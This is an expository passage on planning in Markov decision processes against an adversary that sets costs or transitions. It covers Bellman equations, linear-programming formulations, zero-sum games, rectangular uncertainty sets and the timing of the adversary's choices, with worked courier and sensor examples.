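# Planning in a Markov decision process when an adversary can change costs or transitions

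## Markov decision processes, linear programs and zero-sum games

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions whose results are partly random. At each step the decision maker, or planner, observes the current state and picks an action. The state and action determine the cost of that step and the probability of each possible next state. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s, and it is now used in inventory control, robotics, health care and reinforcement learning. Ordinarily the planner knows the costs and probabilities and can rely on them. In the adversarial version, an opponent chooses them, within limits, to make the planner's cost as high as possible. Methods for this version combine standard MDP theory with linear programming and the theory of two-player zero-sum games.

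### States, costs and policies

A finite MDP has finitely many states and actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ costs $c(s,a)$ and moves the system to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In some applications the cost also depends on the next state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that if the transition probabilities are fixed, replacing this cost with its average over the next states does not change the problem.

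Suppose a courier must carry a parcel from a depot to an address. There are two states, the depot and the address, and two actions at the depot, taking the north route at a cost of 2 or the south route at a cost of 3. Either route leads with certainty to the address, where the problem ends.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A history-dependent policy may use all states and actions so far, a Markovian policy uses only the current state and the time, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. A policy is deterministic if it always prescribes a single action, and randomised if it prescribes probabilities; $\pi(a|s)$ denotes the probability with which a stationary policy takes $a$ in $s$. Stationary deterministic policies are the easiest to store and carry out. Randomised policies can also be hard to justify. Grand-Clément gives the example of medical treatment, where the planner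 would have to explain to practitioners why treatment depends partly on a random number generator. With two actions in each of 20 states, there are $2^{20}$ stationary deterministic policies, a little over a million, so trying them all is impractical.

The planner wants a low expected total cost, but a process that never stops can run up an infinite bill. One remedy is to discount. The planner then minimises

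$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1,$$

so that a cost $t$ steps away counts only $\gamma^t$ times its face value. The other remedy is to give the process an end. In a stochastic shortest-path problem there is a goal state which costs nothing and which the system never leaves, and the planner minimises the undiscounted cost of getting there. The courier's problem is of this kind.

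Eaton and Zadeh studied stochastic shortest-path problems in 1962 as pursuit problems, in which one tries to intercept a randomly moving target. Others used the terms "first passage" and "transient programming" before Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis introduced the name "stochastic shortest path" in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*. The discounted problem is a special case. Guillot and Stauffer (2017) note in *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* that discounting is equivalent to having a fixed probability $1-\gamma$ of ending up in the goal after any action.

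Without discounting, some condition must rule out policies that avoid the goal forever at zero cost. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis define a proper policy as a stationary policy that reaches the goal with probability one from every state. They assume that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has infinite cost from at least one state. The second assumption holds automatically if every action outside the goal has positive cost.

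### The Bellman equation and value iteration

Let $v^*(s)$ be the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve from state $s$ onwards. The planner pays for one action and then faces the same kind of problem from the next state, so

$$v^*(s)=\min_a\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v^*(s')\Big].$$

This is the Bellman equation. For a shortest-path problem one sets $\gamma=1$ and $v^*(\text{goal})=0$. For the courier it gives $v^*(\text{depot})=\min(2+0,\,3+0)=2$.

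In larger problems the unknown $v^*$ appears on both sides of the Bellman equation. Value iteration finds it by substituting any initial guess $v$ into the right-hand side, taking the result as the new guess, and repeating. Let $T$ denote one round of this. With discounting, if two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, applying $T$ to both leaves them differing by at most $\gamma d$, because an average of differences cannot exceed the largest of them. The Bellman equation therefore has exactly one solution, and the error after $t$ rounds is at most $\gamma^t$ times the initial error. With $\gamma=0.9$, 22 rounds cut the error to at most a tenth; with $\gamma=0.99$, this takes 230 rounds. Grand-Clément gives a stopping rule for rewards that also applies to costs. If one more round would change no entry by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, the guess is within $\varepsilon$ of $v^*$,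 and the greedy policy, which takes a minimising action for that guess in each state, costs at most $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ more than the optimum.

The same equation shows why the planner can ignore history. If we run any policy, even a history-dependent one, for one step from $s$ and add the discounted value of $v^*$ at the state it reaches, the expected total is at least $v^*(s)$. This is because $v^*(s)$ is the minimum over all actions, and a random choice among actions costs an average of theirs. Repeating the argument gives the same bound for any number of steps. As the number of steps grows, discounting shrinks the final term towards zero, so the policy's own cost is at least $v^*(s)$. A greedy policy with respect to $v^*$ attains this bound and can be chosen to be stationary and deterministic, so a single such policy is optimal from every starting state.

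The discounted argument can fail in shortest-path problems because a round of value iteration may not bring two guesses closer together. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give an example with one state besides the goal, where the planner can stay at a cost of 1 or move to the goal at a cost of 2. Each round of value iteration replaces a guess $v$ by $\min(1+v,\,2)$. Two guesses below 1 both increase by 1, so the distance between them stays the same. Value iteration still converges, going from 0 to 1 to 2 and staying there. Under their assumptions, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis prove that it converges to the true value from any starting guess, though without a guaranteed geometric rate. In another of their examples, the planner can move between two states forever at no cost, or leave at a cost of $-1$. Moving between the states forever is an improper policy with finite cost, which violates the assumptions,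 and the Bellman equation has infinitely many solutions. For example, a value of $-5$ in both states satisfies the equation, although the true value is $-1$.

### A linear program over values

A linear program asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. The Bellman equation is not linear, because of the minimum, but one can split that minimum into separate inequalities, one for each action. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, write the shortest-path problem with start state $s_0$ as

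$$\text{maximise } v(s_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(s)\le c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\ \text{ for all } s,a,$$

with $v(\text{goal})=0$. For the discounted problem one multiplies the probabilities by $\gamma$.

The linear program maximises $v(s_0)$, even though the planner wants low costs, because the constraints $v\le Tv$ allow only underestimates of $v^*$. Since $T$ preserves inequalities, applying it repeatedly gives $v\le Tv\le T^2v\le\cdots$, and this sequence converges to $v^*$. Every feasible $v$ is therefore at most $v^*$ in every state. As $v^*$ is itself feasible, the largest possible $v(s_0)$ is $v^*(s_0)$.

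The courier's linear program maximises $v(\text{depot})$ subject to $v(\text{depot})\le 2$ and $v(\text{depot})\le 3$, which gives 2. The north constraint holds with equality, and the south constraint has a slack of 1, the extra cost of the south route.

Grand-Clément points out that a policy read off this program can be suboptimal. The objective maximises the value at the start state only, so the values elsewhere may be too low. Suppose the south route crosses a bridge, reaching the bridge has cost 0, and the courier incurs the route's cost of 3 there. The constraints become $v(\text{depot})\le 2$, $v(\text{depot})\le v(\text{bridge})$ and $v(\text{bridge})\le 3$. The optimum is still $v(\text{depot})=2$, but a solver may return any $v(\text{bridge})$ between 2 and 3. If it returns 2, the two routes look equally good, and a greedy courier may go south and incur a cost of 3. In Grand-Clément's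 own example, stated for rewards, such a greedy policy earns 1/4 where the best policy earns 1/2. Maximising the sum of $v(s)$ over all states instead of $v(s_0)$ fixes this, because the solution must then equal $v^*$ at every state.

### A linear program over visit frequencies

Every linear program has a dual, which has one variable for each constraint of the original. Here there is one constraint for each state $s$ and action $a$, and the corresponding dual variable $f(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, starting from $s_0$. These values are called the policy's visit frequencies, or its occupancy measure. In the discounted problem, a visit at time $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$ of a visit.

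The expected cost is linear in these numbers. Each time the planner takes $a$ in $s$, it adds $c(s,a)$ to the total cost, so the expected total is $\sum_{s,a}f(s,a)c(s,a)$, or $f\cdot c$ for short. A policy's frequencies $f$ don't depend on the costs, so once the planner has them, it can find the policy's expected cost under different costs $c'$ with one more multiplication, $f\cdot c'$.

Not every list of non-negative numbers can be a list of visit frequencies. The planner leaves a state as often as the planner enters it, counting the start as one entry:

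$$\sum_a f(s',a)=\mathbf{1}[s'=s_0]+\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,f(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s' \text{ other than the goal.}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[s'=s_0]$ is 1 for the start state and 0 otherwise, and in the discounted problem a factor $\gamma$ again multiplies the probabilities. Guillot and Stauffer derive these equations by writing down, for each time step, the probability of being in each state, and adding up over all times. When every action has a certain result they reduce to the familiar conservation law for a flow through a network. The second linear program is then

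$$\text{minimise } \sum_{s,a}f(s,a)\,c(s,a)\quad\text{subject to flow conservation and } f\ge 0.$$

To relate the two programs, take any feasible $v$ and any feasible $f$. Multiply each inequality $v(s)-\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)v(s')\le c(s,a)$ by $f(s,a)$ and add them all up. The right-hand side is then $f\cdot c$, and flow conservation cancels every term on the left except $v(s_0)$. Hence $v(s_0)\le f\cdot c$, so each feasible $v$ gives a lower bound on the planner's minimum cost and each feasible $f$ gives an upper bound. By strong duality for linear programs, the best lower and upper bounds are equal. Equality requires $f(s,a)=0$ wherever the corresponding inequality is strict, so an optimal planner never takes an action $a$ in state $s$ for which $c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)v(s')$ exceeds $v(s)$ at the optimal $v$.

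The courier's second program minimises $2f_N+3f_S$ subject to $f_N+f_S=1$, with both frequencies non-negative. Its solution is $f_N=1$ and $f_S=0$, with a cost of 2, the same as in the first program. The zero south frequency is consistent with the slack in the first program's south constraint.

From a feasible $f$ one recovers a stationary policy by taking each action in proportion to its frequency:

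$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{f(s,a)}{\sum_b f(s,b)}.$$

If the denominator is zero, the policy never visits $s$, and any action can be assigned there. In the example where staying has cost 1 and leaving has cost 2, the frequencies $f(\text{stay})=1$ and $f(\text{leave})=1$ satisfy flow conservation. On average, the planner acts twice in the state and enters it twice, once at the start and once after staying. The formula gives a policy that chooses each action with probability $1/2$ at every step. This policy stays once on average before leaving, so its expected cost is $1\cdot1+1\cdot2=3$.

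The change of variables matters because the cost is not convex in the action probabilities. Grand-Clément's illustration is essentially a planner who chooses left or right at each of two successive forks and arrives safely only by making the same choice twice. "Always left" and "always right" both succeed every time. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that tosses a coin at each fork and fails half the time, because the probability of a path is the product of the action probabilities along it. Averaging their visit frequencies instead gives a policy that tosses a coin only at the first fork, then goes left at the left-hand fork and right at the right-hand one, so it always arrives safely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this change as turning a non-convex problem in $\pi$ into a linear one in $f$. The linear form also makes it easy to add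 side conditions, since a cap on a second cost, such as fuel, adds only one inequality to the program.

Every feasible $f$ is an average of this kind, except that it may also include a circulation, a closed flow that satisfies the conservation equations without coming from the start state. To prove this, Guillot and Stauffer take a deterministic policy that reaches the goal using only actions with positive frequency in $f$. They subtract the largest multiple of that policy's frequencies that leaves no entry negative, then repeat with the remainder. Each round reduces at least one action's frequency to zero, so the resulting mixture contains no more deterministic policies than $f$ had positive entries. Any circulation left over matters only if its cost is negative, which Guillot and Stauffer rule out by assumption. Under discounting no circulation can exist, because a fraction $1-\gamma$ of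 any flow is lost at each step. The corners of the feasible set are therefore the deterministic policies. Since a linear program that has an optimum attains it at a corner, this gives a second proof that the planner need not randomise when the costs are fixed.

These programs are slightly older than the papers now usually credited for them, Manne (1960) and d'Epenoux (1963). Manne's discussion paper *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models* (1959) took as unknowns the joint probabilities $x_{ij}$ of being in state $i$ and making decision $j$. *Management Science* published the work in April 1960 as *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions*. Manne applied the method to inventory control and minimized the average cost per period, so his unknowns were long-run proportions rather than discounted totals. Wolfe and Dantzig (1959), in *Linear Programming in a Markov Chain*, name Manne,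 d'Epenoux and R. M. Oliver as originators, citing a French article that d'Epenoux published in 1960, and prove that an optimal solution needs only one action per state. D'Epenoux's *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem* (1963) treats the discounted case.

### Zero-sum games

A zero-sum matrix game has two players and a table of numbers $M$. One player picks a row $i$, the other simultaneously picks a column $j$, and the row player pays the column player $M_{ij}$. The rows and columns are the players' pure strategies. Suppose a driver chooses between two car parks while an inspector chooses which of them to visit. The first car park costs 1, with a fine of 3 if the inspector is there; the second costs 2, with a fine of 1. The driver pays:

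| | Inspector at first | Inspector at second |
|---|---|---|
| Driver parks in first | 4 | 1 |
| Driver parks in second | 2 | 3 |

If the inspector can predict the driver's choice, the driver does best to choose the second car park and pays 3. If the driver can predict the inspector's choice, the inspector does best to visit the first, and the driver pays 2. The driver's payment differs by 1 depending on which side can predict the other, so no pair of pure strategies is stable.

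Both players can do better by randomising. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies; the opponent may know the distribution but not the outcome of the draw. Suppose the driver uses the first car park with probability $p$. The expected cost is $4p+2(1-p)=2+2p$ if the inspector visits the first car park and $p+3(1-p)=3-2p$ if the inspector visits the second. The driver minimises the larger of these by making them equal, at $p=1/4$, where the expected cost is 2.5 whatever the inspector does. The inspector can visit each car park half the time, which makes the driver's expected cost 2.5 in either. Neither player can guarantee a better result, so 2.5 is the value of the game.

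The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928, says that every finite table has such a value:

$$\min_p\max_q\sum_{i,j}p_iM_{ij}q_j=\max_q\min_p\sum_{i,j}p_iM_{ij}q_j,$$

where $p$ and $q$ range over the mixed strategies of the row and column player. With mixed strategies it no longer matters who has to reveal their strategy first.

von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, sets out the standard proof, which also shows how to compute the answer. Against a given $p$, the column player's mixed replies yield averages of what the pure columns yield, so the worst case is always some pure column. The row player can therefore solve a linear program: minimise $z$ subject to $\sum_ip_iM_{ij}\le z$ for every column $j$, with the $p_i$ non-negative and adding up to 1. The dual of this program is the column player's own problem, to find the $q$ that guarantees the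 highest payment, and strong duality makes the two optimal values equal.

People often call the minimax theorem and linear programming duality equivalent. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) says they are equivalent "in a very strong sense", with each following from the other by a simple reduction, though it notes that deriving duality from minimax needs special care. Von Stengel shows that Dantzig's classic 1951 argument for that direction has a gap, and that the assumption that fills it is strong enough to prove duality directly. He also gives a complete proof. Solving games by linear programming needs only the easy direction, from duality to minimax.

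An MDP can be written in the same format, with a row for each stationary deterministic policy and a column for each possible list of costs. Without an opponent, the courier's table has one column, with entries 2 and 3. Mixing the two routes would give an average cost between 2 and 3, so the courier always goes north and the value of the game is 2.

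## Specifying what the adversary can change, when, and what each side sees

Suppose an adversary wants to make the courier's trip as expensive as possible. The adversary may be able to raise a route's cost, for example with a toll, or change where the route leads, for example with a diversion that sometimes returns the courier to the depot, or both. These changes may stay fixed once the courier sets out, or the adversary may revise them at every step. Either the courier commits to a policy first and the adversary responds, or the adversary commits first. The adversary may or may not see which way the courier turns, and the courier may or may not notice the toll. The adversary also works within limits, such as a maximum toll or a list of roads it can close. Changing any of these assumptions can change both the planner's best policy and the difficulty of finding it.

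Changing costs or transitions differs from attacking the planner's observations, where an opponent falsifies what the planner sees of the current state, and from attacking the planner's actions, where an opponent replaces the action the planner chose.

### Costs, transitions or both

An adversary who changes only the costs cannot affect a given policy's visit frequencies $f$, so the policy's worst case is the maximum of $f\cdot c$ over the allowed cost vectors $c$. In the leading example of McMahan and colleagues, a robot crosses a mapped building in which an opponent has placed sensors. The cost of being in a place is the number of sensors that observe it, so each placement gives one cost vector, and the adversary chooses from a finite list. *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability* (McMahan, 2006) also allows any convex set of cost vectors,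 meaning one that contains every average of its members. This covers an opponent who plans in a second MDP, provided that the first planner's costs depend linearly on the opponent's visit frequencies.

The same model fits some problems with no opponent. McMahan and colleagues imagine a contest for welding robots with three judges, any of whom can eliminate a robot. One judge prefers speed, another low power consumption, and the third precision. If we turn each judge's preferences into a cost vector and plan for the worst of the three, we get the policy whose lowest score is as high as possible.

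An adversary who changes transitions also changes the visit frequencies, so the expected total cost is no longer linear in what the adversary controls. Suppose each attempt at the north route costs 2, and a diversion returns the courier to the depot with probability $p$ on each attempt. The expected number of attempts is $1/(1-p)$, so the expected total cost is $2/(1-p)$. This is 2 without the diversion, 4 at $p=1/2$ and 20 at $p=0.9$. Grand-Clément attributes the greater difficulty of uncertain transitions to this loss of linearity. When only the costs are uncertain and the planner cannot observe them, every closed and bounded set of cost vectors has an optimal stationary policy, but guaranteeing one when transitions are uncertain requires further assumptions.

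If the adversary controls both costs and transitions, costs that depend on the next state add a complication. Such a cost is usually replaced with its average over the next states, but computing that average now involves multiplying two quantities that the adversary chooses. Grand-Clément gives an example with an action that either stays in the current state or moves to another. At one extreme, it always stays, and moving would cost 0. At the other, it always moves, and moving costs 1. Halfway between, it moves half the time and moving costs 1/2, so the average cost is 1/4, not the 1/2 you would get by averaging the two extremes. A convex set of cost-and-transition pairs can therefore produce a non-convex set of average costs and transitions. Grand-Clément proves that even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can then be NP-hard, which means that no efficient general algorithm is known,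 although the original set is convex and the adversary's choices in different states are independent. The problem becomes tractable again if costs depend only on the current state and action.

### Limits and rectangular sets

The adversary chooses transition probabilities from the uncertainty set $\mathcal P$. This set may be a short list of scenarios, or it may contain all transition probabilities within some distance of a nominal model, the one that holds if the adversary does nothing. Planners often build such a set from data, with no real opponent in mind. Grand-Clément notes that if the set has at least a 95% chance of containing the true probabilities, then there is at least a 95% chance that the policy's true cost is no higher than the worst-case cost the planner computed.

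For computation, the shape of the set often matters more than its size. Let $\mathcal P_{sa}$ be the set of permitted distributions of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. The uncertainty set is rectangular by state-action pair, or sa-rectangular, if

$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal P_{sa},$$

so that the adversary may combine any permitted choice at one pair with any permitted choice at another. Let $\mathcal P_s$ be the set of permitted combinations of distributions for all the actions in state $s$. The uncertainty set is rectangular by state, or s-rectangular, if

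$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s}\mathcal P_{s}.$$

In an s-rectangular set, the adversary's choices in different states are independent, but its choices for two actions in the same state may restrict each other. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, and the same definitions apply to sets of costs.

Suppose the adversary can make diversions more likely on the roads of a city. If each road has its own limit, the set of transition probabilities the adversary can choose is sa-rectangular. If each junction has a limit on the total increase over the roads leaving it, the set is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular. If a single storm determines the increase on every road, or one budget covers the whole city, the junctions are linked and the set is neither.

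When the adversary's choices in different states are linked, the planner's best action in one state can depend on where the process might have started. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, converted here to costs, the planner makes a single decision and the adversary picks one number $t$ between 0 and 1 that applies in both states. In state A the actions cost $t$ and 2, so the planner should choose the first. In state B a safe action costs 1 and a risky one costs $2-2t$. If the process always starts in B, the adversary sets $t=0$, which makes the risky action cost 2, so the planner should play safe. If a coin toss decides between A and B, lowering $t$ to raise the cost of the risky action also lowers the cost in A. Taking the risky action half the time in B then gives an expected cost of 3/4 for every $t$, whereas always playing safe there gives an expected cost of 1 in the worst case, at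 $t=1$.

No policy is optimal for both starting conditions, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a policy that is optimal for every starting condition. This is why the robust Bellman equation, which handles each state separately, relies on rectangularity.

### One choice for the whole process

In the basic robust MDP, the planner fixes a policy, which may depend on the history, and the adversary then picks transition probabilities from $\mathcal P$ that hold for the whole process. A planner who faces a fixed but unknown model can learn about it. Grand-Clément shows how much this can help in an example with only two possible models. The example uses rewards instead of costs, so the planner wants a high total and the adversary a low one.

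From the start state, one action leads to a good state and the other to a bad state, and from either of these the process returns to the start. Each visit to the good state earns 1. In one model the left action leads to the good state, and in the other model the right action does. A stationary policy that goes left with probability $x$ reaches the good state with probability $x$ in one model and $1-x$ in the other, so the best choice is $x=1/2$. Rewards can come only at times 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the policy guarantees

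$$\tfrac12(\gamma+\gamma^3+\gamma^5+\cdots)=\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma^2)},$$

which is about 2.37 at $\gamma=0.9$. A planner with a memory can toss a coin the first time, see where the action leads, and from then on always take the action that leads to the good state. Only the first reward is then in doubt, and the guarantee rises to

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}+\frac{\gamma^3}{1-\gamma^2}\approx 4.29.$$

A planner who knew the model from the beginning would earn 4.74, only 0.45 more than one who has to learn it. Knowing the time without remembering the outcome would not help, since the planner would still not know which action is good.

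This advantage depends on the adversary having only two models. If any mixture of the two is also available, the adversary can choose the even mixture, in which both actions lead to the good state half the time. Then there is nothing to learn, and every policy earns 2.37. More generally, Grand-Clément proves that a stationary policy is optimal whenever the set of models is closed, bounded, convex and s-rectangular.

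Convexity alone is not enough. Another of his examples, which I convert to costs by reversing signs, has two states and an unknown probability $p$ that the next state is the first one, whatever the current state and action.

At each step the planner bets on whether the state will stay the same or change. A bet on "same" costs 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong; a bet on "change" gains 1 if it is right and costs 1 if it is wrong. The best stationary policy bets on "same" two thirds of the time, and its average cost is 1/3 per step for every $p$. The planner can instead follow that policy for two steps, then always bet that the next state will be the first one that came up. After that, the average cost per step is $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4. With $\gamma=0.9$, the worst-case discounted total costs are 3.33 for the stationary policy and 2.66 for the learning policy. The possible values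 of $p$ form a convex set, but the uncertainty set is not rectangular because the same $p$ applies in both states.

### Who commits first

A policy's worst-case cost presumes that the planner commits first and the adversary replies, knowing the policy's probabilities but not the outcome of each draw. If the adversary had to commit first, the planner could fit the policy to the adversary's choice and would never do worse. Writing $C(\pi,P)$ for the expected total cost, we have

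$$\min_\pi\max_{P\in\mathcal P}C(\pi,P)\;\ge\;\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\min_\pi C(\pi,P).$$

In the car-park game, the two orders gave the same value once both players could randomise. Grand-Clément shows that they also agree in an MDP if the adversary chooses costs from a closed, bounded and convex set, or transitions from such a set that is also s-rectangular. Convexity is unnecessary for sa-rectangular sets, because the adversary can make each action as bad as possible separately, without knowing how the planner will choose among them. The order does matter with the two models above, where the planner earns 4.29 when committing first and 4.74 after seeing the adversary's choice.

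### A new choice at every step

An adversary that chooses again at every step may have more or less information when it chooses. Grand-Clément distinguishes three timings, and in all of them the adversary remembers the earlier states and actions.

Suppose the adversary sees the current state and the planner's action before picking the transition probabilities. Only the probabilities for that state-action pair matter at that step, and choosing them does not restrict later choices. Constraints in $\mathcal P$ that link different pairs therefore have no effect, and the adversary is as strong as one who chooses from the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains $\mathcal P$. The same holds for costs. If the adversary has only one toll booth but can place it after seeing which road the courier has taken, the effect is the same as a toll on both roads.

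If the planner's policy is stationary, this adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP whose states are the pairs $(s,a)$ and whose actions are the permitted distributions. Such an MDP has an optimal stationary policy, so the adversary can do equally well by making a single choice from the enlarged set at the start. The planner also has an optimal stationary policy, which can be deterministic because the adversary sees the action before choosing a distribution, so randomising doesn't conceal it.

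If the adversary sees the state but not yet the action, it must make a single choice that covers every action available in that state. Links in $\mathcal P$ between actions in the same state now restrict the adversary, but links between states still do not. Replacing $\mathcal P$ with the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it gives an equivalent problem. The planner again has an optimal stationary policy but may have to randomise.

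In the example with a good and a bad state, the reward the planner can guarantee depends on when the adversary chooses between the two models. If the adversary chooses once, the planner can guarantee 4.29. If the adversary chooses again on each return to the start state, before seeing the action, the planner can't use past outcomes to predict the next one. Its best strategy is then to toss a coin every time, which lowers the guarantee to 2.37. If the adversary sees the action first, it can always send the process to the bad state, and the planner earns nothing.

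These problems are closely related to stochastic games, which Shapley introduced in 1953. In a stochastic game, two players' actions together determine the payoff and the probabilities of the next state. The players take turns if the adversary sees the planner's action before moving, and move simultaneously otherwise. Players of a stochastic game can remember each other's past choices, whereas the planner in a robust MDP sees only the resulting states. Grand-Clément explains that this difference does not matter under discounting if the sets the adversary chooses from are closed and bounded, and also convex in the simultaneous case, because both sides then have optimal strategies that ignore the past.

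### An adversary who cannot see the current state

In Grand-Clément's remaining timing, the adversary chooses before seeing the current state. At each step it must choose one member of $\mathcal P$ itself to cover every state the process might be in, so constraints that link the states still apply. If $\mathcal P$ is s-rectangular, not seeing the state doesn't hurt the adversary, because it can prepare the worst choice for each state in advance. Otherwise the adversary faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the decision maker does not see the state and acts on a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states.

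The adversary knows the previous state and action and the probabilities chosen for them, and these give the belief $b$ about the current state. Against a stationary policy $\pi$, the highest total cost that the adversary can impose satisfies

$$w(b)=\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\sum_s b(s)\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,c(s,a,s')+\gamma\,w\big(P(\cdot|s,a)\big)\Big].$$

This is a Bellman equation over beliefs. The adversary picks one $P$ for all states, weighting the effect of $P$ in each state by that state's probability under $b$. It then learns $s$ and $a$, so its next belief is $P(\cdot|s,a)$.

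Such an adversary can gain by varying its choice over time, even when the planner has no decisions to make. Suppose a process has two states and one action, and the planner pays 1 whenever the state changes. (Grand-Clément has the planner earn 1 whenever it does not change, which is equivalent.) One model sends both states to the first state, the other sends both to the second, and the adversary may use any mixture of the two. If the process starts in the first state, the adversary can make the state change at every step by alternating between the models, beginning with the one that leads to the second state. With $\gamma=0.9$, the total cost is then 10. If the adversary keeps the same mixture throughout, the total is at most about 5.01. A fixed model that always switched states would also cost 10, but the adversary cannot choose it because both states must share the same transition probabilities.

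The planner may need to vary the policy over time as well. Grand-Clément's example again uses rewards, with $\gamma=1/2$. The process starts in state A or state B with equal probability, and the adversary does not see which. The planner wins 1 by reaching a good end state from A. Under one model, going left from A wins, going right loses, and B always leads to a loss. Under the other, going right from A wins, going left loses, and B leads to A, so the planner can still win after starting in B.

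All of these transitions are certain, so the adversary knows when the planner is in A for a second chance. The planner's best option is then to toss a fair coin, which guarantees 1/2, or 1/4 after discounting. Let $z$ be the probability of going left from A at the first step. The planner's expected reward is $z/2$ under the first model and $(1-z)/2+1/8$ under the other. These are equal at $z=5/8$, which guarantees 5/16. A stationary policy has to use the same $z$ for the second chance, where it guarantees only the smaller of $z$ and $1-z$ before discounting. Its best choice is $z=3/5$, which guarantees 3/10. The better policy goes left with probability 5/8 at first and 1/2 later, so it depends on the time step but not on past states.

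### What the planner sees

McMahan and colleagues assume that the planner cannot observe the adversary's effect on the costs. Their robot can measure the cost of moving or running into an obstacle, but it cannot tell when a sensor is watching. They consider this assumption reasonable when the planner has no way to observe the effect, or observes it too late to use the information, as in a game that the robot loses as soon as a sensor detects it. In other situations, the assumption can lead to poor policies. For example, the robot would never plan to check whether a path is being watched before following it.

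Under this assumption, the expected total cost is the same whether the adversary draws a cost vector once from a distribution or draws a new one from it at every step. McMahan and colleagues point out that this holds because the planner cannot react to the draws and the total is linear in the costs. They apply the result to a guard who has many cameras but only one monitor, and who should pick a camera at random at each step. The equivalence does not extend to transitions. In the example where the planner incurs a cost for each change of state, suppose the adversary tosses a coin to choose between the two unmixed models. If it tosses the coin once for the whole process, the state changes at most once, and the expected cost is 0.5. If it tosses the coin again at every step, the state changes half the time, and the expected cost is 5.

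If the planner sees the costs it incurs, it faces a POMDP in which the adversary's cost vector is the hidden state and each observed cost helps identify it. McMahan and colleagues note that POMDPs are hard to solve, whereas linear programming solves the version without cost observations in polynomial time. For this reason, they define a history as a record of states and actions, without costs.

Grand-Clément calculates how much observing rewards helps in an example with one state and two actions, where the adversary decides once which action earns 1 per step and which earns 0. A planner who cannot see the rewards can guarantee only half the maximum total discounted reward, or 5 at $\gamma=0.9$. A planner who can see them tries one action at random and switches if it earns 0, which guarantees $\tfrac12+\gamma/(1-\gamma)=9.5$. As with transitions, the advantage disappears if the adversary's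 set is convex, because the adversary can then make both actions earn 1/2. Grand-Clément proves that observing rewards never improves the guarantee when the set of possible rewards is closed, bounded and convex. The no-observation assumption therefore matters most when the adversary cannot blend its options, as when it must put a sensor in one place or another and a robot able to detect the sensor would learn where it is.

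The planner may also learn between runs of the process. In the repeated games McMahan describes, the planner commits to a strategy for each round and then sees either the whole cost vector or only the total payoff. The usual measure of success is then regret, the planner's total cost minus that of the best single policy in hindsight.

The table shows which type of problem each main combination of assumptions leads to. All rows except the one on repeated episodes are for discounted problems with closed, bounded sets.

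| What the adversary chooses | When, and who sees what | Type of problem | Form of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | Once; planner does not see costs | Zero-sum game, linear in visit frequencies | Stationary, perhaps randomised |
| Costs from a finite list | Once; planner sees costs incurred | POMDP for the planner | May depend on history |
| Costs from a convex set | Once; planner sees costs incurred | Same game as without observation | Stationary, perhaps randomised |
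| Transitions | Every step, after seeing the action | Turn-taking game with an sa-rectangular set | Stationary and deterministic |
| Transitions | Every step, after seeing the state but not the action | Simultaneous-move game with an s-rectangular set | Stationary, perhaps randomised |
| Transitions from a set that is not s-rectangular | Every step, before seeing the state | POMDP for the adversary | May depend on time or history |
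| Transitions from an sa-rectangular set | Once | Same as choosing after the action | Stationary and deterministic |
| Transitions from a convex s-rectangular set | Once | Same as choosing before the action | Stationary, perhaps randomised |
| Transitions from any other set | Once | General robust MDP | May depend on history |
| Costs, transitions or both | Anew in each episode | Online planning, measured by regret | Changes between episodes |

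## Computing a policy when the adversary chooses the costs

Suppose an opponent hides one sensor on either the north or the south route. The courier cannot detect the sensor, and using the watched route costs an extra 4. The courier's total cost is then:

| | Sensor on north | Sensor on south |
|---|---|---|
| Courier goes north | 6 | 2 |
| Courier goes south | 3 | 7 |

A courier who always takes the same route can guarantee a cost of at most 6 by going north, but can do better by randomising. If the courier goes north with probability $p$, the expected cost is $6p+3(1-p)=3+3p$ with the sensor on the north route and $2p+7(1-p)=7-5p$ with the sensor on the south route. The larger of the two is smallest at $p=1/2$, where both equal 4.5. The courier cannot guarantee less than this, because if the adversary puts the sensor on the north route with probability 5/8, the expected cost is 4.5 on either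 route.

A table works here because the courier makes only one decision. In a larger MDP, the table would need a row for every deterministic policy. Using visit frequencies instead avoids listing them all.

### The planner's linear program

Let the adversary choose from a finite list of cost vectors $c_1,\dots,c_k$. A policy with visit frequencies $f$ has expected cost $f\cdot c_i$ against $c_i$, so its worst-case cost is the largest of these $k$ numbers. The planner can minimise that largest number by adding one variable $z$ to the program for an ordinary MDP:

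$$\text{minimise } z\quad\text{subject to}\quad f\cdot c_i\le z\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,k,\quad\text{flow conservation},\quad f\ge 0.$$

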